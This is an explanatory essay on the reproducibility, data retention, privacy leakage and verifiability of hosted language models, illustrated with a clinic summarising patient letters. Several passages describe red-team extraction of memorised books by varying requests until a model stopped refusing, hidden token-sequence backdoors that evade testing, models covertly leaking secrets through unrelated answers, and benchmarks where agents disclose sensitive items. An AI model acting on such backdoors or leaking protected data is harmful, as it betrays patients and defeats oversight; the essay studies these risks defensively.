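The server had always been deterministic in one sense, because the same set of simultaneous requests would have produced the same set of answers every time. But the clinic, like any customer, sees only its own request, so the effect of the others looks like chance. This is Lee's point about what counts as input.

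The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 42. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. Total output fell by 56%, because the slower routines applied to all eleven. Their alternative generates text at full speed and rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, only for the requests that need it. More recently, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. The guarantee holds for a fixed set-up, so changing the hardware can still change the answers. Even so, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) seems right to call bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem".

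### Deterministic and still opaque

Suppose the clinic runs set-up (b) on one machine with a fixed seed and handles one letter at a time, so the same letter always gives the same summary. If one summary leaves out the bisoprolol, the drug will still be missing however many times the staff rerun the letter.

This does help an investigator, who can change the letter one word at a time and know that any change in the summary comes from the edit. But repeating the same run would not explain why the model left the drug out, or show what it will do with tomorrow's letter, which is a different input. Similarly, according to ACM Queue, a model might recall a fact for 99% of the plausible ways of asking and fail for the other 1%, even without any randomness in generation. Someone who asked in one of the bad ways would get the same wrong answer every time.

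A backdoor doesn't need randomness either. It could alter the summary every time a letter mentions a politician, and the clinic's tests would still give consistent results if none of the test letters mentioned one.

### Random and well understood

The messaging apps described earlier depend on programs whose output should be unpredictable. To encrypt a message, an app needs a secret key, and a key generator that gave everyone the same key would be useless. If the generator draws 128 independent random bits, all 2¹²⁸ possible keys are equally likely, and an attacker's chance of guessing the key on the first try is about 3 in 10³⁹. We can calculate this from the design without generating and examining many keys.

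Some kinds of key require large prime numbers, and programs commonly find them with the Miller–Rabin test, which itself uses random numbers. The program picks a large odd number, then a second number at random, and does a calculation with the two that a prime always passes. Mathematicians have proved that a number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible second numbers. After 40 independent rounds, the chance that it has passed them all is at most

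(1/4)⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰

or less than one in 10²⁴. Two runs of this program may use entirely different random numbers, but the bound covers every number that anyone might give it, including those that nobody has ever tested. A programmer could still make a mistake in writing it, or use a poor source of randomness. Even so, there is an exact statement of what the program should do, and a reviewer can check the code against it.

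The sampling step in a language model is just as well understood. Anyone can calculate how often each token will appear from the three scores in the table. But nobody can predict which scores the weights will give to a letter they have not tried without running the model on it. Fixing the seed does not change this, because it only removes the randomness in the sampling step.

### What variation costs the user

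Variation still causes practical problems, starting with testing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size and the number and version of graphics processors can all change a model's answers, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. The effect is especially strong in models that write out long reasoning first, because an early difference can affect more of the text that follows. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Some of those changes may have cancelled out in the total score. But a clinic that compares two models on 200 letters, and finds that one omits a drug four times and the other six, should repeat the test before relying on the difference. When sampling is on, a model that omits the drug from a particular letter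 once in a hundred runs has a 99% chance of passing a single test on that letter.

Incidents are also harder to reconstruct. If a patient is harmed because a summary left out a drug, an investigator who runs the letter through the model again may get a correct summary. The clinic then has to rely on a saved copy of the original output, which is more patient data to protect. A hospital that deletes chats within 30 days, as Bonn must, may no longer have that copy. With deterministic inference, the clinic could recreate the summary from the letter in the patient's file, as long as it had kept the same weights, software, settings and type of machine. Even that may not be enough in set-up (c), because an agent also reads web pages and emails that may have changed since.

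Finally, variation makes it harder to show that a provider ran the model it promised. *DiFR* notes that if inference were exactly repeatable, someone with the same weights and set-up could rerun a request and look for any difference. But providers use many kinds of hardware and software, so an honest provider's answers may differ slightly from the checker's, and the checker has to decide how much difference is suspicious.

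## What a hosting provider keeps, and what it can prove

In set-up (a), the clinic sends the whole letter to the provider. Encryption protects it in transit, but the provider's machines have to decrypt it before the model can summarise it. Olejnik writes in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that some smaller platforms may relay prompts through several other services, and that users cannot see who handles their text.

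The letter can then remain in the model's working context, in the provider's logs and, if the provider trains on it, in the weights of a later model. Deleting it means something different in each place.

### Where the letter can stay

The working context is the sequence of tokens the model is processing and the numbers the serving code has already computed from them. The serving code holds these numbers in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Once the summary is complete, other requests can overwrite them. But customers often send the same long instructions many times, so providers save work by keeping the numbers for a while. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, even for customers whose data it has otherwise agreed not to retain.

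Sharing such a cache between customers can leak information, because answers come back faster when the opening of a prompt is already cached. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted models, cites attacks that use this timing difference to infer what other customers have sent.

Logs and chat histories are ordinary database records. Each has an identifier and belongs to an account, so a program can find the clinic's letter, delete it and let the backups expire. The main difficulty is finding every copy. For example, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately.

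Weights have no such record to find. During training, a program takes a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted each token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the text more probable. In symbols,

W_new = W_old − η · g(W_old, x)

where x is the text, g is how steeply the error rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because g depends on the current weights, each step depends on all the steps before it.

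A toy model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record. After the record 10 the weight is 5, and after the record 4 it is 4.5. If someone then wants the 10 deleted, subtracting the step of 5 that it caused would give −0.5. But a model trained only on the 4 would have a weight of 2, because its step towards the 4 would have started from 0 instead of 5.

Anyone can work out the right correction for a model with one weight and two records, but with billions of weights and trillions of tokens, the dependable method is to retrain the model without the record. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust an existing model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the record. Confirming that these methods have worked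 is hard, because a model may stop reproducing the text of a letter while the letter still affects its other answers.

Providers don't promise to unlearn individual chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat will not enter future training, but remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. The US Federal Trade Commission, however, has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they had built from it.

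### What the terms allow

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic treated personal accounts differently from business customers. The table below compares personal accounts with the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. In addition to the pages already named, it draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and OpenAI's description of its consumer services.

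| Service | Training on the content | Usual deletion | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Depends on the user's settings | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Chats already separated from the account; security and legal needs |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Abuse-monitoring logs within 30 days | Some features store data until the customer deletes them; legal needs and preventing harm |
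| Claude, personal account | If the user allows it | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if training is on; up to 2 years if flagged as misuse |
| Anthropic API | Not by default | Within 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged as misuse; legal needs; features with longer storage |

A provider may hold years of chats from a user who has never deleted any. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors see consumers' content to investigate abuse, answer support requests, deal with legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

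Default settings matter because few people change them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they had to rely on a notice in the chatbot because Amazon's written policies did not mention the subject. Anthropic had previously used only the chats of people who opted in, but changed this during the study.

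The researchers also found that the companies typically exclude business customers' data from training. A doctor who pastes a letter into a personal account may therefore expose it to training, even though the clinic's contract forbids that. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them. Anthropic has separately said it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Either measure could miss other details in the letter that identify the patient, such as being the only midwife in a named village.

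Business customers can sometimes get a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero data retention never applied to personal ChatGPT plans. Even for businesses, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some API features, including its agents service, do not qualify.

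In 2026 these agreements began to conflict with efforts to detect misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look harmless, so a provider that keeps no requests may miss the pattern. In June, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic says it records all human access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. The rule also applied to customers who bought the models through another company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes some models available only to customers who let it retain their data and share them with the model's developer.

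Businesses objected, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been moving towards similar solutions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a plan to keep the monitoring data on cloud machines that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, last extended in November, still sets 30-day retention as the default but offers eligible customers zero retention until the new system is ready. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that run across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the type of risk detected. The customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys for it.

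OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep content that its software flags and have staff review it. A clinic with a zero-retention agreement would want to know whether it covers the model and features the clinic uses.

### When a court wants the logs

A provider that intends to delete a chat may be legally barred from doing so. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that users were angry when they discovered that their deleted chats still existed.

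According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but a month later OpenAI still held some data from April to September under legal restrictions.

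The disclosure of about 20 million logs, which Rescorla mentions, came from a separate order in the same case. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of consumer conversations and give it to the plaintiffs, and in January 2026 a higher-ranking judge upheld the order. The plaintiffs wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so most people whose chats were in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute.

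Any cloud service that stores readable data carries the same risks of disclosure, theft and misuse. A clinic that already keeps its letters on a vendor's machines has accepted those risks with one company, and using a hosted model means accepting them with another. Unlike ordinary storage, a hosted model also creates the possibility that a letter could end up in a model that other people use. Customers with zero retention escaped the preservation order because the provider had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

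### How models memorise text

A model can reliably predict a patient's phone number only if it memorised the number during training, because the number follows no pattern, whereas it can predict "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter because thousands of letters end that way. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of the risks in healthcare, explains how attackers use this difference. They have the model generate a large amount of text and look for passages to which it assigns a far higher probability than a second model does. The review adds that rare and unique sequences are especially vulnerable, and that even well-trained models can memorise data.

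How easily a passage comes out depends on the probability of each token in turn. For a passage of 50 tokens, the chance of an exact copy is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 99%, the whole passage appears in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per token, the rate falls to about 0.5%, and at 50% it is less than one in 10¹⁴.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) computed the probability that a model, given a short stretch of a book, would continue it word for word. Most models had not memorised most of the books. But 42% of the first Harry Potter novel was in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time.

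Hosted models have filters and training meant to prevent such recitation. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. They recovered 76.8% of the same novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but produced 95.8% after the researchers tried many small variations of the request. GPT-4.1 needed far more variations and stopped after 4%.

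These experiments show that a provider's safeguards may fail to stop a model from reproducing memorised text, but not that anyone could recover the clinic's letter. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, and a famous novel appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations. The letter would probably appear once.

### Inferring whose records trained a model

An attacker can learn something about a patient without recovering any text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives the example of a model trained only on people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train it also learns that the patient has the disease.

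The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data. A model might put the chance of pneumonia in a chest X-ray at 78%. The attacker compares this figure with those from similar models that were not trained on the image. Researchers usually measure success by the AUC, which here is the probability that a model trained on a record is more confident about it than a model that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect inference.

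*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, June 2026) measured this separately for each patient, using seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and health records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models on different random halves of the patients, then compared the roughly 100 models trained on a given record with the roughly 100 that were not. Each patient's score was the highest among their records, since identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the training data.

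Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset it was almost always right for a few patients. An average can easily hide these patients. If the attack has an AUC of 1 for one patient in 1,000 and 0.5 for the rest, the mean is 0.5005.

Larger models put more patients at risk. On a set of skin images, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest model compared, while about one in ten did with the largest. Minorities in the data were often overrepresented among the most vulnerable records. In the emergency-department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were among those records more than twice as often as expected from their share of the data.

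The researchers also attacked two published X-ray models as an outsider might, using one other public model for comparison, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The attacks needed no graphics processor. These two figures are not comparable with the rest because the training records came from different hospitals than the records not used in training.

These models all assign diagnoses, so the results may not carry over to language models. The attacker also needs at least part of the patient's record, although for some emergency patients age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough. Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the model. In the study, stronger protection made the attack less successful.

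A test across all patients can show little risk even if a few of them are highly exposed, so earlier, more reassuring findings do not rule out such exposure. *SoK* (2024) concludes that current attacks may not pose severe risks for models that analyze electrocardiograms, and *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) reports no clear separation between patients inside and outside the training data of a health-records model. Removing identifying details from the training data does not prevent the attack. *De-identification is not enough* reports an AUC of 0.79 against a model trained on about 8,000 de-identified hospital notes.

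The effect on patients may go beyond privacy. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. In some cases, the predictions seem to depend on the patient's identity rather than the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

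Suppose the clinic suspects that a provider trained on its letters. Staff give the model the first half of the bisoprolol letter and ask it to continue, but in 100 attempts it never produces the second half. If the second half has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, there is still a 60% chance that all 100 attempts will fail. A different opening might have worked better. The provider may also have trained the model to refuse such requests, as Anthropic does for personal data.

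The letter may also have affected the weights without becoming recoverable, as the record 10 affected the toy model. Membership inference can detect some of this weaker influence, but it can also fail. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that the standard version substantially underestimates how much a model leaks. Extracting the letter's text is stronger evidence if the text is distinctive and the model could not have got it elsewhere. So outside tests can sometimes show that a provider broke its promise not to train, but they cannot confirm that a provider kept it.

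### What attestation can show

A provider can offer better evidence about what happens to the letter during inference. The usual method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's other software and its administrators cannot read. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about which software is running there. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, both use it. In outline:

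1. The provider records a hash of each version of its server software in a public log, as in binary transparency.
2. When a server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads, from the lowest-level code upwards.
3. The server creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which can decrypt it and never leaves the protected environment. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes and the public key.
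4. The user's device checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hashes match a version in the log. If they don't, it sends nothing.
5. The device encrypts the request with the public key, so that only this server, running this software, can read it.
6. The server runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and discards the request.

The statement proves only which code is running. Someone still has to read that code and confirm that it does not store requests or send them elsewhere. Apple publishes its server software so that outside researchers can do this. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's comparable service because its assurances are hard to verify when the code is closed and there is no binary to inspect.

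A provider that knew who was sending a request could also try to steer that person to a compromised server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that Apple hides users' identities from itself by sending requests through relays run by Fastly and Cloudflare. This protection would fail if the relay companies colluded with Apple. In Meta's system, the security firm Trail of Bits found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key, then use the key to identify who sent a request, despite the relay. The standard Meta was using already required a safeguard against this. Apple publishes its keys in its log, where users can check whether everyone receives the same ones.

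The same technology can protect the provider. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the weights also arrive encrypted, and the server gets the key only after attestation. A model developer could then run its model on a hospital's or cloud company's machines without revealing the weights.

Users still have to trust the hardware's maker. In Apple's case, the same company designs the chip and runs the service. Researchers with physical access have defeated some trusted execution environments, so it matters who can enter the data centre. Even on a genuine server, reviewed code can contain a bug nobody noticed.

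In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems. The argument is convincing for confidentiality. With a contract, the clinic has only the provider's word that nobody keeps the letter, whereas with attestation and published code, independent experts can check much of that claim. But the clinic cannot add this protection to a service that lacks it. Zhou and colleagues found that customers needed the provider's help to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against that provider.

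Attestation also provides little evidence that the summary is right. The hashes can include the weights, which would show that the server loaded a particular model, but they would be just as valid if that model left the bisoprolol out of the summary or contained a backdoor.

### Checking that the provider ran the promised model

Most hosted services offer no attestation, and a provider could save money by quietly using a smaller model or cruder arithmetic. A reseller that claims to pass requests to a well-known model has the same opportunity. Zhou and colleagues call the missing property service integrity. For every request x in the customer's workload, it requires

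D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

where M* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answered, D measures how far apart the probabilities of their possible outputs are, and ε is a small allowance for rounding. The bill must also match the tokens used. They compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covered this from the customer's side.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, compare the ways of checking:

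| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on graphics processors | About 20% on Nvidia's H100 | Needs particular hardware |
| Cryptographic proof of every answer | Too high for commercial services | Existing systems need whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern graphics processors |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Low | A provider that knows the test may evade it |
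| Proofs for a random sample of answers | About 1% | Misses rare or targeted cheating |

A cryptographic proof lets the provider show that an answer came from a model it committed to in advance, without revealing the weights. In Guo and colleagues' own method, the last in the table, an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and later demands proofs for them. To allow for rounding, the proof establishes how far the scores behind each token differ from those of the committed model at full precision. A substituted model produces larger differences than the small, stable ones caused by honest rounding.

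Few audits are needed if cheating is common. Suppose the provider cheats on a fraction α of requests and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers, without ever accusing an honest one. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.01α)

requests. For α = 10% this is about 3,000, which is trivial for a service that handles billions. The method assumes a provider that cheats to save money and therefore does so often. One that gave different answers only to a single clinic, on one request in a million overall, would require about 300 million audits. Nor does any of this show whether the provider kept the letter.

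### When the provider changes the model

A provider may also replace the model, either openly or under the same product name without telling anyone. The new version can be better, and a model that never changed would become outdated as drugs and guidelines changed. But the clinic's experience with the old version may not apply to the new one.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. In one example, a doctor enters the details of two patients who are alike in every relevant way, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The second diagnosis is not more likely to be right for the second patient just because it came from a newer version. Two hospitals that update their copies of a system separately can also get different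 diagnoses from the same details on the same day.

Conventional software changes too, but a programmer with the source code can compare two versions and see which lines differ. Comparing two sets of weights yields billions of changed numbers. Hatherley also points to experiments in which people who had learned when to rely on a system performed markedly worse after an update, until they learned how the new version behaved. A doctor who knows that the summaries never omit a drug may have stopped checking for omissions, and could miss one after an update.

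Business customers can reduce the problem by requesting a fixed version of a model. OpenAI's API offers dated versions, such as a GPT-5.5 model from 23 April 2026. Customers normally have to trust the provider that a version hasn't changed, although attestation that included the weights could confirm it. When the provider eventually retires that version, the clinic can run a set of saved letters through the replacement and compare the summaries. This would show if a new summary left out a drug that the old one included, but it might miss a change that affects only letters unlike the saved ones.

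## Why testing and proof do not show that a model protects data

Running saved letters through a new model can show whether the summaries are still accurate. Testing whether a system keeps a secret is harder, because a program can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose the clinic tells employers how long a worker will be away for an appointment, using this program:

```
1  minutes = 20
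2  if "psychiatric" in letter:
3      minutes = 60
4  notice = "Appointment: " + str(minutes) + " minutes"
5  send_to_employer(notice)
```

An employer who knows how the clinic books appointments can tell from "60 minutes" that the letter contains the word "psychiatric", even though they receive none of its text. A filter that searched outgoing messages for text from the letter would not detect this disclosure.

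### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition that covers this kind of leak. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with group H if

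out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w))

for every sequence w and every user u in H, where out_u is what u sees at the end. Suppose G's commands include creating a file that H must not know about. A user in H who asks for the file has to get the answer "no such file" whether or not it exists.

The same idea applies to a single program with a secret input s and a public input p. If O(p, s) is what the observer sees, noninterference requires

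O(p, s) = O(p, s′)

for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′. If the program uses random numbers, each possible output must have the same probability under both secrets. The five-line program fails, because two letters that differ only in the word "psychiatric" produce different notices. Without lines 2 and 3 it passes, and anyone can see why: the notice then depends only on a constant.

One pair of letters is enough to show that a program violates the property, but showing that a program has it takes a proof that no such pair exists. Goguen and Meseguer described four steps, of which only the last is purely mathematical: find out what the community needs, write this down as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement.

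### The proof for seL4

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In the 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a variant of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They divided the machine's programs and memory into partitions, with a policy stating which partition may send information to which. They assumed that all programs in all partitions were malicious and working together.

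Under the theorem, a partition's contents after each step can depend only on its own earlier contents, on the scheduler that chooses which partition runs, and on the partition now running, if the policy lets that one send to it. The proof is 27,756 lines long, and software called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of it. The project took about 51 person-months and relied on an earlier proof that the C code meets its specification, which Murray and colleagues put at 25 person-years. Heiser (2026), in another article called *seL4*, gives 11 person-years for it, leaving out the work on tools that other projects could reuse.

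The work uncovered leaks that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own reference could detect whether another partition still held one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such reference where no partition can reach it.

A proof holds only under its assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

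- the hardware works as the model describes;
- about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct;
- devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved;
- for confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The Foundation says the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. For some types of processor, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, since a separate tool checks the compiled binary against the C code. That check also deals with Thompson's attack for this one program.

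Five years after the proof, researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor flaw that lets a program infer secrets from how long operations take. Böhme counts this as a violation of the property that Murray and colleagues had verified. That seems a little harsh, because they had explicitly excluded timing channels and the theorem is still true. But the harm to a patient whose letter leaked through Spectre would be the same either way.

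The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was finished in 2026, and that release 17.0.0 fixed faults in code outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had found. As of March, the proofs covered only machines using a single processor core. Heiser also notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. The clinic's records system would take far more work than that.

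### What the clinic could ask for

A summary that satisfied noninterference towards the doctor would be useless, because it would read the same whatever the letter said. The clinic can only require noninterference towards people who should not learn the letter's contents. In set-up (b), an outsider sees no output, so O(p, s) never changes and noninterference holds whatever the weights are, as long as the isolation works.

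In set-up (c), the search engine has to see something. An agent that looks up a drug interaction must reveal the name of the drug, but not the patient's. The clinic can state this exactly. Let d(s) be the part of the letter that the observer may learn. The requirement is then

if d(s) = d(s′), then O(p, s) = O(p, s′).

Here d(s) is the list of drugs, so two letters about different patients who both take bisoprolol must lead to the same search. If ordinary code picks drug names from a fixed list and builds the search from them, a programmer can prove that it meets this requirement. If the model writes the search terms, someone would have to prove the same thing about the model's weights, for every possible letter.

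There is evidence that current models do not satisfy even simple requirements of this kind. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret. None of the models revealed it in 160 direct requests. The researchers then made harmless, unrelated requests and trained a second program to guess the number from the answers. For two of the models, the program recovered two-digit numbers every time, and for one it recovered 82% of four-digit numbers. Two others leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits. The proposed explanation is that a model avoids a value it has been told to protect, which leaves a pattern in its other answers.

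The attacker must know the length of the number and have studied the same model beforehand, and the instructions must single out a particular item as secret, so this method could not reconstruct the clinic's letter. A second experiment was closer to the clinic's situation. The researchers tried to infer facts such as health conditions from routine text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for invented users. At the same rate of false alarms, their program detected 14% of the true facts, compared with 8.2% for a judge that only read the text. As with the five-line program, a filter that looks for the secret in the output misses some of what the output reveals.

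### Which disclosures are appropriate

Writing down d(s) is easy for a drug search, but for most of what an agent sends, it requires judging who should know what. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) holds that privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on, such as consent or a legal duty.

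Changing one of the five can change the answer. In an example from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and Jordan has given permission to share this. The person asking may be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Even with Jordan's permission, few people would treat these requests alike, and what to tell the relative depends on the family.

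Some norms are already written down, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes test sets built from the US health-privacy law HIPAA and from court decisions. A rule such as "never send a diagnosis to an employer" is easy to formalise. But the law leaves much to the judgement of the people involved, and new situations keep arising. Even if a specification listed all of today's rules, nobody could prove that it captures what patients and doctors expect, because, as Heiser says of seL4, such expectations are informal.

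Researchers therefore measure models against human judgements. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, all since superseded, on 125 simulated office tasks, such as reporting to a manager. An agent searched emails, notes and calendars and then wrote the message. Each task typically had four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. The table shows four of the nine models.

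| Model | Tasks with at least one improper disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. An agent that sent blank messages would have a perfect score in the first two columns. Models that conveyed more also tended to disclose more. Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates.

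The measurements are uncertain. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels in 82.5% to 95% of cases, and the language model that scored the messages agreed with people in 83% to 91%. Even an agent with no recorded violations would have matched some labels that people dispute, at least one in twenty. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a similar benchmark for agents that operate a computer, cautions that its labels may not suit other cultures, organisations or users.

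Models can improve at this. In *It Takes Two* (2026), special training reduced a small model's violation rate from about 26% to under 5% on a test in which personal details accumulate over 48 tasks. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training on harmless data can undo a model's ability to judge what to share, so a clinic that tunes a model on its own letters would need to repeat any earlier test. In November, *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tested four models in simulated conversations in which someone asks for personal information. All four always gave it to the people entitled to it, but they also gave it to people who were not.

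### What a clean test shows

Suppose the clinic settles on a definition of a leak, tests its agent on 10,000 letters and finds none. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For 10,000 tests it is 0.0003, so the agent could still leak 300 letters in a million. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the clinic would need three million clean tests.

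The calculation assumes that the clinic notices every leak. If its checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 600 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. The clinic would learn much less from 10,000 variations on the same 50 letters.

More importantly, the bound covers only letters drawn from the same source as the test letters. A clinic that tests a model on last year's letters learns little about how it will handle letters from a new hospital that writes in a different style or attaches scanned forms. Rescorla points out that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even when they closely resemble its training data. A reviewer of the five-line program can see that only one word affects its output and test letters with and without that word, but nobody has a comparable list of what affects a language model's output.

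Böhme goes further and argues that failing to find flaws gives no evidence about whether an exploitable one exists. This is too pessimistic for accidental errors, since 10,000 tests without a leak show that leaks are uncommon in ordinary letters. The claim is much closer to the truth when someone has hidden a flaw on purpose.

Imagine a backdoor that makes the agent forward a letter whenever it contains a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

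50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

possible triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about ten billion years. A letter of 600 tokens contains 596 five-token sequences, so the clinic's 10,000 test letters would cover at most about six million. An attacker would choose a sequence that never occurs in normal letters. The measured leak rate would then be zero, and the bound of 300 in a million would be perfectly correct. It just wouldn't help on the day the attacker sent a letter with the trigger in it.

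Trying triggers one by one is the crudest way to search, and scanners that use the weights can do better against some backdoors.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

A proof could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tested, as the seL4 proof does. Programs called neural-network verifiers attempt such proofs. The user supplies a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. The verifier proves the claim for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

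A tiny network shows how this works and why it gets difficult. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 2, and the network computes

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − b.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1. The quickest method tracks only the range of each number. Since a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, y must be between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that a and b rise together. So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. For x up to 1, b is 0 and y equals x. For x above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is 1. The claim holds in both cases.

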